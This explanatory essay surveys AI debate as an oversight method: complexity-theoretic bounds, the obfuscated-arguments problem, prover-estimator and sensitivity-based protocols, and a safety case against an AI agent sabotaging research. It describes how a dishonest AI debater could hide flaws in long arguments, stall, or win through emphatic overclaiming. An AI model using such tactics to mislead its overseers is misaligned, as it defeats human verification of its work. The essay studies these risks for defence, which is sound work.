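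Some arguments are too long to write down. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Writing one line per step at a billion lines a second, Alice would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Bob's critique would still be short, because he can name any line with 100 bits. Halving the disputed part of the computation in each exchange settles the dispute in 100 exchanges, and most theorists doubt that any fixed number of exchanges would be enough for all computations of this kind.

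Even in such a debate, the judge can read very little. The main theorem of the 2026 paper is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

The debate query complexity of a problem f, written DQC(f), is the number of bits the judge has to read to decide a debate about it. PSPACE/poly is the class of problems that debate can settle if the judge also has notes, which may depend on the length n of the question but not on the question itself. For every problem in this class, DQC(f) is at most proportional to log n.

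In the proof, Alice and Bob debate as before. Alice then writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob names one gate for the judge to check. If they are debating a position in Go by playing it out, they still have to make every move, because each move answers the one before. Only the scoring changes, with Alice counting the points in writing and the judge checking the line that Bob disputes. Writing out the computation replaces the judge's work after the debate but doesn't shorten the debate itself.

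The paper's estimate is that the judge needs only around 20 bits for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is optimistic, because the theorem allows the number of bits to be any fixed multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question. If the judge's working takes n³ gates, the bound is about 63 bits. That is still very little, but each bit is one symbol in a formal record, and a human checking one step of a contract law argument would have to read much more.

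One result in the paper does remove rounds. If the judge never reads either message of some pair, however the debate goes, the debaters can skip that pair. Later messages may respond to the skipped ones, so the honest debater imagines that the opponent sent some arbitrary message, such as 0, and continues from there. This works because a strategy that wins against every possible message also wins against the imagined one.

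A judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places, so no debate needs more than 2^ℓ pairs of messages. For 23 bits, the limit is about 8 million pairs, far more than a single critique. The condition that the whole argument be written out is also strict. In the lamp debate, the judge reads only two of Alice's million lines, but she must write them all because Bob could have named any of them.

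### A proved cost of losing one message

Nobody has proved that longer debates need their extra rounds, but there is such a proof for a related task called pointer chasing. In this task, Alice and Bob cooperate, and each has a notebook of n pages. Every page contains the number of a page in the other person's notebook. They start on page 1 of Alice's notebook and follow the numbers back and forth between the two notebooks. They want to know whether the kth number they find is odd or even.

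If they take turns to send the next number, they need k messages of log₂ n bits. With 1,048,576 pages in each notebook and k = 16, this comes to 320 bits. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a simple proof that if they may send only 15 messages, any method that is always right needs at least n/8 bits, which is 131,072. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) proves that even a method that may be wrong a third of the time needs a number of bits proportional to n/k + k. That expression is about 65,000 here, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor.

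Mao and colleagues also describe an easy way to do without the last message. At the start, Alice and Bob tell each other whether each number in their notebooks is odd or even. Since neither knows which page they will end on, they have to do this for every page, which takes about two million bits.

The gap nearly closes for long chains. According to *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025), once k reaches √n, or 1,024 for these notebooks, following the chain takes almost as many bits with unlimited rounds as with one round too few.

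These theorems do not carry over directly to debate. Alice and Bob have to take turns because each can see only one notebook. A debater who could see both would list all 16 numbers in one message, and the judge would check the one that Bob disputed. But the theorems do prove how much longer a message may need to be when its sender has not yet heard what it should depend on, as in the fire-station debate.

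### Why algebra cannot save the rounds when people judge

A single exchange can settle an exponentially long argument. In *Making games short* (1997), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian had the judge send private, random questions to two competing debaters at the same time. Neither debater sees the other's questions or answers, so there is no critique. Kol and Raz (2014) explain in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* that one such exchange settles exactly the problems in PSPACE. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, they settle every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time.

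Kol and Raz found a trade-off for ordinary circuits like the one in the lamp table. For a circuit of depth d and r exchanges, the total length of the messages is about d^(1/r) times a factor that grows slowly with the circuit's size.

The method turns each stage of the computation into a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree in at most 10 places, so a judge who checks a false one at a place chosen at random from 10,007 will catch the error at least 99.9% of the time. A random check of the lamp record would find a single wrong line only about once in a million tries. The algebra spreads every error over nearly the whole record, so the judge does not need Bob to locate it.

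A second debater also saves rounds. With only one debater, the judge has to keep each test point secret until the debater has committed to a polynomial, which takes a separate exchange for each test. With two, the judge can send the point to one debater and ask the other for the values along a whole curve that passes through it. The second debater has to commit without knowing the test point, so the judge can send all the questions at once.

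But the method needs a formula for every step. If a and b are bits, "a AND b" is ab, and "a OR b" is a + b − ab. These formulas also work for numbers that are not bits. For a = 5 and b = 7, they give 35 and −23. The judge's tests use inputs like these, which mean nothing in the original computation. Human judgment is a black box, and nobody has a formula for it. If one step is the question "Does this study have a clear methodological flaw?", a person can answer it for any real study, but not for a point three-sevenths of the way from one study to another.

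Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the theorem IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can query arbitrary black boxes. Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, showed that for several natural kinds of black box, there are no useful proofs that a checker can verify by reading randomly chosen parts. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, considered a black box that gives random answers. If a computation makes t queries to it, a single prover can't reliably convince a checker who makes far fewer than t queries, even over many rounds and even if a dishonest prover could make only a limited number of queries.

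Two black boxes may differ in their answer to just one question. A checker who asks 1,000 of a million questions will miss that one 99.9% of the time, so a prover can pass off the result for one box as the result for the other. In a debate, Bob can tell the judge which question to ask.

Barbara and colleagues note that short proofs become possible again for certain black boxes with extra algebraic structure, but human opinion has no known structure of that kind. Their theorem covers a single prover, so it does not show that two debaters need many rounds in front of a human judge. Some other method might still avoid those rounds, but Feige and Kilian's does not work here as it stands.

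### When the human answers are noisy

People also disagree, which makes a written-out argument harder to judge. Suppose 60% of people would answer "yes" at each of a thousand steps. Alice could write "no" wherever it suited her, and the judge could not fault any single line, because 40% of people would have given that answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore designed a protocol for this case in which the debaters build the record one step at a time. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes". Each debater then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine which answer goes into the record. Bob can stop the debate at any step to dispute Alice's probability, and the judge then polls people about that step only. A computation of T steps takes up to T rounds, but Bob still makes only one critique.

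In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of ratings is proportional to K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the individual answers. If no answer's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. K can be as large as T, and then the debate saves nothing. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of ratings grows, but not for planning how many to collect in practice.

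All these protocols also depend on Bob finding the faulty step. In the lamp debate, he can keep his own record and compare it with Alice's, because both of them know which computation she is supposed to follow. If Alice chooses her own argument, Bob has no correct version to compare it with, so he has to predict whether a human would accept each step. The 2023 paper assumes that the debaters can do this very accurately, and acknowledges that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

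## What can extra rounds do when the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

Suppose Bob knows Alice's conclusion is false but can't tell which of her steps is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is long, leads to a false conclusion, and contains only a few bad steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false but not where the bad steps are, so Alice needs no more skill than Bob. Bob can honestly say only that each step is probably right and that at least one is wrong.

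A dishonest critic can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the judge hears the same exchange in both cases. If the judge accepts every argument in which the critic can't point to an error, Alice's false one will be accepted, and if the judge rejects them all, the sound ones will be rejected too.

Irving and others had recognised that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that in ordinary debates between people, a dishonest debater can often cause this deliberately.

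### A number with no factors

Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has published. Suppose Alice claims that the number has no factors except 1 and itself. She picks a number X and makes two sub-claims: there is no prime factor below X, and there is none above X. Bob knows that at least one sub-claim must be false, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But he can't say which one. If he could do that reliably for any X, he could factor the number.

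Longer debates don't help Bob. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice can limit her case to that range. Each time Bob picks a part, she splits it at a point where the factor seems equally likely to be on either side. After about a thousand splits they would reach a single number, which the judge could test with one division.

In the debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half Alice had miscounted. Here, the right sequence of choices would reveal the factor, which he cannot find, so he has to guess. The chance of guessing right a thousand times in a row is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. After 20 guesses, the chance that the disputed range still contains the factor is about one in a million. Once Bob chooses the wrong half, everything Alice says about the remaining range is true.

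### How little another step tells the judge

In a halving debate, Bob uses the rounds to tell the judge what he knows about where the flaw is. If an argument has 1,024 steps and Bob knows which one is flawed, he can lead the judge to it in ten choices. If he is guessing, his ten choices lead to a random step, and the judge is no more likely to see the flaw than if Bob had guessed a line of the fully written-out argument in a single critique.

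Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice's conclusion is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, all 1,024 steps are correct. The table shows the chance that the conclusion is false after the judge has checked some random steps and found no errors.

| Steps checked | If a false argument has 1 bad step | If a false argument has 128 bad steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.98% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 20.7% |
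| 100 | 47.4% | below 0.001% |
| 900 | 10.8% | 0% |

One debate checks one step, so if an argument has a single bad step, the debate changes the judge's confidence by about 0.02 percentage points. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to check most of it or robust, meaning that it can fail only if many of its steps are wrong.

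If only one step is bad, the judge has to check about 900 of the 1,024 steps to bring the risk of missing it down to around a tenth. Barnes and Christiano remark that if there is enough computing power for that, both debaters may as well write out their whole proofs and have a checker, such as a model trained to imitate a human, go over them. The checker has to read everything because Bob can't name the faulty line.

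Extra rounds are more useful to a critic who knows the answer but needs space to give it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes plausible but misleading arguments that take a long time to refute, which a dishonest debater can use to stall until the judge runs out of patience. In one of its formal examples, the dishonest side raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, much like objecting that a passport will arrive too late when an expedited service is available. This delays the honest side by one round, so one more round would offset the delay.

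### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano's evidence comes from debates between people who knew some physics, in front of judges recruited online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. One of the questions, Barnes told Filan, was what happens to the water level when icebergs containing various things melt.

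The authors believe that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They published three examples as trees, with each claim resting on the sub-claims below it. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim, and at the early forks they couldn't tell which half contained it. A reader pointed out that in a tree about a ball on a string, the honest debater gave the probabilities that someone would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

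The parts of honest trees published for comparison were also long and fragile. There were already around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. In a tree about three icebergs, more than 20 nodes had led to only one claim that the judge could check directly. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined a certain node, because the debater hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would support it.

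At the ends of the honest branches, the largest disagreement was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. Even disagreements this small can compound. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 29%. A dishonest critic can therefore cast doubt on a sound conclusion while conceding that every step is very probably true.

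To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which the authors call probably unreasonable. The threshold was so high because they scored probabilities with a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes overconfidence. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the opponent says 96%, the honest answer has the better expected score only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure the claim is true.

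Another rule deducted a few points from debaters whenever they chose which claim to examine next. A critic who knows where the flaw is recovers these points by exposing it, but one who is guessing loses points at each level and nearly always ends up at a true claim. A longer debate can therefore leave the honest side worse off under this rule.

These debates are suggestive, but they don't show how common the problem is. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. The team also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. In free-form debates, it was less clear that obfuscation gave a dishonest debater any extra advantage, because ambiguity and changing the subject already worked.

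### Why limited debaters leave only MA

Barnes and Christiano extended the 2018 paper's result from PSPACE to NEXP by adding cross-examination. In NEXP problems, every "yes" answer has a proof that can be exponentially long but can be checked step by step. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real AI systems to have that, but the authors hoped that an AI's own concepts would guide it through arguments far too long to write down.

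They now consider this too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they write, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is named for Merlin and Arthur, the prover and judge in Babai's games. Merlin sends one written argument, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, tossing coins if he wishes. If the right answer is "yes", some argument passes the check at least two-thirds of the time, and if it is "no", every argument fails at least that often. MA is therefore like NP, except that the checker may use chance. Many theorists suspect that the two classes are the same.

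This is itself a collapse, because MA lies inside Σ₂P, the class that unlimited debaters can settle with a proposal and one critique, and MA doesn't need the critique. If Barnes and Christiano are right, realistic debaters can't reach the classes from Σ₂P up to PSPACE that unlimited debaters reach by adding rounds, and one written argument with a randomised check does as well as any number of rounds.

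This is an analogy rather than a proved theorem. The reasoning is that if an argument is too long for the honest debater to check, a liar can put a flaw in it that nobody will find, so the judge can't rely on it. That leaves only arguments that the honest debater can check completely, and these are short enough to write down.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) contains a formal parallel. In its model, the prover has a secret witness and the opponent does not. If the honest opponent is efficient, the debate collapses to an argument by a single prover with the same guarantees, because an efficient opponent with no private information is a program that the judge can, in theory, run.

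In practice, a judge with an hour can't do the work of a critic that needs a data centre, even if both run in polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano accept that debate may still let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided. But those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge needs to read very little, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computation. They list the case of limited debaters as an open problem.

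The limit matters because an AI may be able to answer a question quickly but not write out a proof that a person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument can be short in a form that an AI can judge but impossibly long in one that a human can judge. Human experts have a similar difficulty. According to Barnes and Christiano, they can justifiably be 90% confident of many more answers than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. Some of the experts' concepts rest on experience that they can't easily turn into a chain of simple claims.

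### Can the judge recognise an obfuscated argument?

All this assumes that honest and obfuscated arguments look alike to the judge. In the RSA example they don't, and Barnes and Christiano say the example would probably not be a real problem for debate. Bob offers a short proof that the primality test is always correct. Its two steps are that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always correct. Alice can reply that one of the steps is wrong but she doesn't know which. But finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number, so if she can't find one, that is evidence that the proof is sound. Bob's failure to find the factor is no evidence for Alice's claim, because he would fail whether or not it is true.

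Honest and obfuscated arguments are harder to tell apart in physics. Both kinds were long and could fail at any of many steps. The judge might also be suspicious of an argument that doesn't match how the debater reached the conclusion. But an honest expert who used intuition has to replace it with steps that a layperson can follow, and the result may look just as artificial.

A better clue would be whether the critic could have found a flaw if there had been one. Suppose critics are known to find the flaw in 95% of false arguments of a certain type. If a critic searches an argument of that type and finds nothing, a judge who started at 50% should put the chance that the conclusion is false at about 5%. The proposer can point this out in a single rebuttal, message 3, which can change the verdict even when nobody can find a flaw. That rebuttal would help the judge far more than another thousand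 splits.

It is hard to convince the judge that the argument is of the right type, because a debater may know this only from having seen many examples. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics can look fishy to her because an argument from energy would generally be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which strategies are reasonable. The debaters could also debate whether a flaw would be easy to find, but a feeling that one approach is messier than another is hard to break into steps.

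A judge could also test critics by planting errors in sound arguments and counting how many they find. This would identify critics who are generally poor at finding errors. It would be less useful against an opponent who deliberately chooses arguments whose flaws are hard to find. Experts sometimes miss errors even without such an opponent. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

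### What language models do

The recent evidence on language models is mostly indirect. Models do write false arguments that roughly resemble obfuscated ones. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that are "fluently wrong", with the error in a few unjustified claims on which everything else depends. It examines eight proofs by a Flash model and traces every failure to a premise that the model had assumed without support. But the author could find these flaws, so the proofs were not obfuscated in Barnes and Christiano's sense.

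*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures something closer to Bob's predicament by counting the cases in which a model correctly labels a proof as wrong but can't locate the error. The two best Gemini models rarely did this. That is encouraging for debates over written proofs, although a benchmark doesn't include an opponent trying to make the error hard to find.

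The choice of critic may matter too. *QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs, first used the same model to write and verify them, in separate sessions. The verifier often missed subtle flaws, which the paper attributes to its sharing the prover's habits of reasoning. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) likewise relies on the observation that a model judges another model's proofs competently but its own poorly. Debate training often pits a model against a copy of itself, so some flaws may go unnoticed because both debaters have the same blind spots. A different critic could catch those flaws, but not ones that take infeasible computation to find, such as a flaw that can only be found by factoring RSA-2048.

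Experiments with trained debaters have run into simpler problems first. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 did look for specific mistakes, but they also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a protocol designed to resist obfuscation, but the debaters learned almost nothing. Their sub-claims often had little to do with the claim above them, and the model meant to estimate probabilities usually answered close to 50%. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou had no set of arguments with hidden flaws to test the models on, so their results show that it is hard to train models on the protocol, but not whether the protocol resists obfuscation.

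Training may well produce few obfuscated arguments at this stage, because a debater has little reason to learn a difficult way of deceiving the judge while easy ones still work. In Elasky and Nakasako's coding and puzzle debates, judges often accepted plausible answers that were wrong. Easy deceptions would stop working on better judges, which could make obfuscation more common.

### An assumption in a safety case

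A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. One key assumption is that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments.

One argument for debate compares it with an ideal process, which would take too much computation to run, in which simulated human judges examine every possible argument and counterargument. If debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and the process is nearly always right, then debaters who play well will be mostly honest. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first condition. The ideal process would find the flawed step in such an argument because it examines every branch, whereas a debate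 follows one path and will probably miss it.

In older protocols, according to Buhl and colleagues, a dishonest debater can force a draw with an obfuscated argument. Barnes told Filan that this worried her as much as a win for the dishonest side, because debate is unusable if every debate ends in a draw. Buhl and colleagues base their sketch on prover-estimator debate, which avoids the problem when small changes in probability don't overturn the argument. For other arguments it returns no answer, which may be safe but isn't helpful.

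They say that nobody can yet make a strong case for safety on this basis. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind also treats obfuscation as unsolved and says that research on ways to avoid it is active. Buhl and colleagues say it is an open question whether obfuscated arguments actually emerge. They note that most debate experiments so far were unlikely to reveal the problem, because they used a single reading-comprehension dataset and simple protocols that rarely go deep.

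## Which ways of splitting a claim make a deeper debate affordable?

When Bob can't tell which of Alice's sub-claims is false, he can pick one at random and continue the debate from there. How often he picks a false one depends on how Alice split her claim.

Every split comes with an aggregation rule, which derives the truth of the main claim from the truth of the sub-claims. For most proofs the rule is AND, because the conclusion needs every step. If Alice offers several grounds that would each be enough alone, the rule is OR. For a claim about what most of the evidence shows, the rule is a majority vote. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, everyone agrees on the rule before the debate starts, and Alice then chooses the sub-claims. The rule must give the correct verdict whenever the answers about the sub-claims are correct. So if Alice's main claim is false, at least one of her answers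 must be false, and under some rules, many of them must be.

### Ninety-nine papers

Suppose an AI agent has written a social science study, and Alice defends its claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The rule is to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. There are 99 papers, so Alice needs 50, and she says she has 66. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and the chance that she lied about it is at least 17/66, or just over one in four. He can ignore the other 33 papers because Alice has already conceded them.

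If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single lie is enough to create her majority. Bob's chance of finding that lie can then be as low as one in 50.

| Papers Alice counts in her favour | Fewest lies if her claim is false | Bob's lowest chance with one random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1 in 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 1 in 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 1 in 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 1 in 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 in 50 |

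Under an AND rule with q steps, Alice can always support a false claim with just one lie, so Bob's chance of picking the false step can be as low as 1 in q. Under an OR rule, if the main claim is false, every ground Alice asserts is also false, so Bob finds a lie whichever one he picks.

### Prover-estimator debate

The first protocol to use this idea against obfuscated arguments doesn't ask Bob to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob is an estimator who says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

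1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is "yes". Alice earns a very small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
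4. A random draw from these probabilities labels each sub-claim true or false, and the aggregation rule turns the labels into a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
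6. After the last split, a human judges the remaining piece, and this judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps and needs all of them. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. Bob says the main claim is false and gives each step a 90% chance of being true. If Alice replies that 90% is too low for step 4, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but the tenth time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare an argument like this to a program with all its logic in one giant function, which is probably full of bugs that neither the programmer nor the reviewer can locate.

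But a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when all ten steps are true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each step, so Alice gains little by exposing him. If he does the same at the next level, he will be off by only one point.

The protocol therefore requires Alice's splits to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the probability of every sub-claim can change the verdict with probability at most ρ × ε. For the ten-step argument, ρ is 10. For the 66 papers, it is about 3.9, because Bob can deny Alice's majority only if he is off by at least 26 percentage points on one of the papers, and she can choose that paper. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level so that what Alice wins when she finally exposes Bob outweighs her earlier losses.

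If Alice knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her splits are stable, answering honestly gives her an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. If she sometimes answers falsely, some Bob with only moderately more computing power than she has can limit her average payoff to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she gets right. This guarantee holds only on average, so honesty is her best policy over many questions, but a debate on any particular question may not expose a lie.

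The guarantee is also about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best response. Bob's strategy works against one particular Alice, so he may need a new strategy when training changes her. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times for each update to the prover and trained it directly on the right answers, but its accuracy stayed at around 60%.

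The theorem is far from practice in other ways too. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice earns 1/4,096. The theorem guarantees that she is right on more than 95% of questions only if the splits are stable, and she can answer them correctly, on all but about one question in 400,000. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by a procedure that nobody can run, because every step requires the right answers.

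Brown-Cohen and Irving also assume that Alice and Bob have the same knowledge. Irving told a reader that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways that Bob can't defend against. This matters because Alice chooses which sub-claim to pursue.

### Bob may reject a fragile split

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives that choice back to Bob and doesn't ask him to estimate anything. Alice first answers the question. At each of d levels:

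1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says which are true. She loses at once if the rule doesn't turn these answers into the verdict she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is to errors in the sub-claims. If the result is above an agreed limit, he shows this and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it at the next level.

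At the bottom, the judge answers the one question that remains. Alice wins if her answer is the same.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if they all changed together, would reverse the verdict. When Alice counts 66 papers in her favour, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, and makes the total as small as he can while every sensitive block still weighs at least 1:

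ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every i and Σ_{i∈B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

This is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and the constraints are sums. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice counts only 50 papers, each paper is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.

A second linear program gives the same number from Alice's side. It assigns a weight w_B to each sensitive block:

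ρ = max Σ_B w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every B and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

If Alice picks a block to lie about at random, in proportion to these weights, the verdict is always wrong, but each sub-claim is a lie with probability at most 1/ρ. So ρ measures how thinly she can spread her lies. It is also the smallest value for which the split is ρ-stable, so the two protocols handle the same arguments.

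When Alice's main answer is wrong, correcting all her lies would reverse the verdict, so the lies form a sensitive block. Their combined weight is therefore at least 1, out of a total of ρ. If Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights can differ. Suppose the rule also requires the agent's own data to be genuine. That sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total rises to about 4.9. Bob should ask about the data roughly one time in five and otherwise pick a random paper. If he chose evenly among all 67 sub-claims, he would find fake data only one time in 67.

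### What the new guarantee covers

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. If Alice answers honestly and her splits stay within the limit, she wins against any strategy Bob uses. Bob's sampling catches a false main answer at the stated rate on every question, even if Alice knows where the flaw is and he doesn't. According to the paper, this kind of equilibrium should be easier to reach in training than a Stackelberg one.

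Bob only has to understand the rule and Alice's list, so a simple program that knows nothing about the papers could do his part. The extra rounds in this protocol therefore serve as a spot check. The judge doesn't learn what Bob knows from them, as it does when he halves a computation and points to the half with the error. If Bob did know where a lie was, he could go straight to it, and the paper leaves open whether a better protocol could use that knowledge.

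The guarantee for Alice holds only if she has a split within the limit, and she may not have one even when she is right. With a limit of 4, she needs at least 66 of the 99 papers to support her. With 65, ρ is 4.06, so she loses even though nearly two-thirds of the papers do.

This can reward exaggeration. Suppose 55 papers support the assumption, so Alice's main claim is true. If she reports 55, ρ is about 9 and she always loses. If she reports 66, only 11 of her answers are lies, and Bob picks one of them one time in six. To win, he must then stay on a false claim through all the remaining levels. With five levels, Alice could lose fewer than one run in a thousand. The soundness theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only false main claims. Raising the limit to 10 would let her report 55 honestly, but would also let liars get by with a smaller share of false answers.

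### What another level costs

With one level, this is a single-critique protocol. Alice's answer and her list of papers are message 1, Bob's choice is message 2, and the judge then assesses a whole paper. Each further level adds two messages and gives the judge something smaller to assess, such as one analysis in the paper or one table in the analysis. But Bob has to pick a lie at every level, and each level can divide his chance of success by as much as ρ, so after d levels it may be as low as 1 in ρ^d.

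| Levels | Messages | Bob's lowest chance if ρ = 4 | Bob's lowest chance if ρ = 50 | Pieces in the full tree, 99 per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 312,500,000 | about 9.5 billion |

With ρ = 4 and five levels, Bob needs about 3,070 runs for a 95% chance of exposing a lie at least once, far fewer than 9.5 billion checks. With ρ = 50, he would need about 936 million runs, so it would be quicker to check all 312.5 million pieces on which Alice's bare majorities depend.

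Whether a level is worth adding depends on how much of the judge's time it saves. Suppose that assessing a paper takes eight hours, an analysis 20 minutes and a table five minutes, and that ρ is 4. To have a 95% chance of exposing a lie, the judge has to assess 11 papers with one level, 47 analyses with two or 191 tables with three. This takes 88 hours with one level and about 16 with two. A third level saves no time, because each check is four times as fast but the judge has to make four times as many.

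Mistakes by the judge further increase the number of runs a deeper debate needs. The theorem treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. If the judge instead gives a random wrong answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice loses 1% of her runs in the five-level debate, while a liar may lose only about 1.1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take around 120,000 runs instead of 3,070. An extra level can still be worth adding if people make far fewer mistakes on the smaller question.

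Random descent gives no advantage on a plain conjunction. Each of its q steps is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = q and Bob's chance after d levels is 1 in q^d, the number of pieces in the full tree. Splitting a proof into fewer parts at a time doesn't help. If Alice keeps halving a 1,024-step proof, each split has ρ = 2, well within a limit of 4, but a guessing Bob still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a single bad step. The five levels of papers give him about the same chance in a tree of 9.5 billion pieces.

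### Can a better protocol beat these odds?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a lower bound for the case where people's judgments are a black box. If every split in a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol that reliably checks the tree has to consult human judgment Ω(ρ^d) times, meaning at least some fixed fraction of ρ^d. With five levels, being right 95% of the time takes about 922 human answers for ρ = 4 and 281 million for ρ = 50.

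The proof starts with a protocol that uses fewer questions than this. Changing some set of one person's bottom-level answers would reverse the correct main verdict, but the protocol rarely includes any of the questions in that set. Suppose a second person answers all of those questions differently and every other question the same way. The correct verdict is then different for the second person, but the protocol usually gets the same answers from both people and reaches the same verdict, so it must often be wrong about one of them.

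This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree and has an honest Bob to help, provided the bottom-level questions are all different. Otherwise, one answer could settle many of them. The count includes the times Bob consults human judgment himself, so the result also applies to the full write-out, where the judge may ask only one question but Bob has to go through the entire record to find it.

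Real judgments are more predictable than the answers of a black box. A reviewer who rejects one paper because of its sampling method will probably reject others that used the same method, so one answer can be informative about many sub-claims. The paper does not rule out protocols that rely on a weaker assumption about how people judge.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a low-degree polynomial describes all of a black box's answers, a checker needs to consult the black box only once and needs no second debater. They call this a first step towards handling black boxes that a simple machine learning model could learn, but nobody has shown that human judgment is such a black box.

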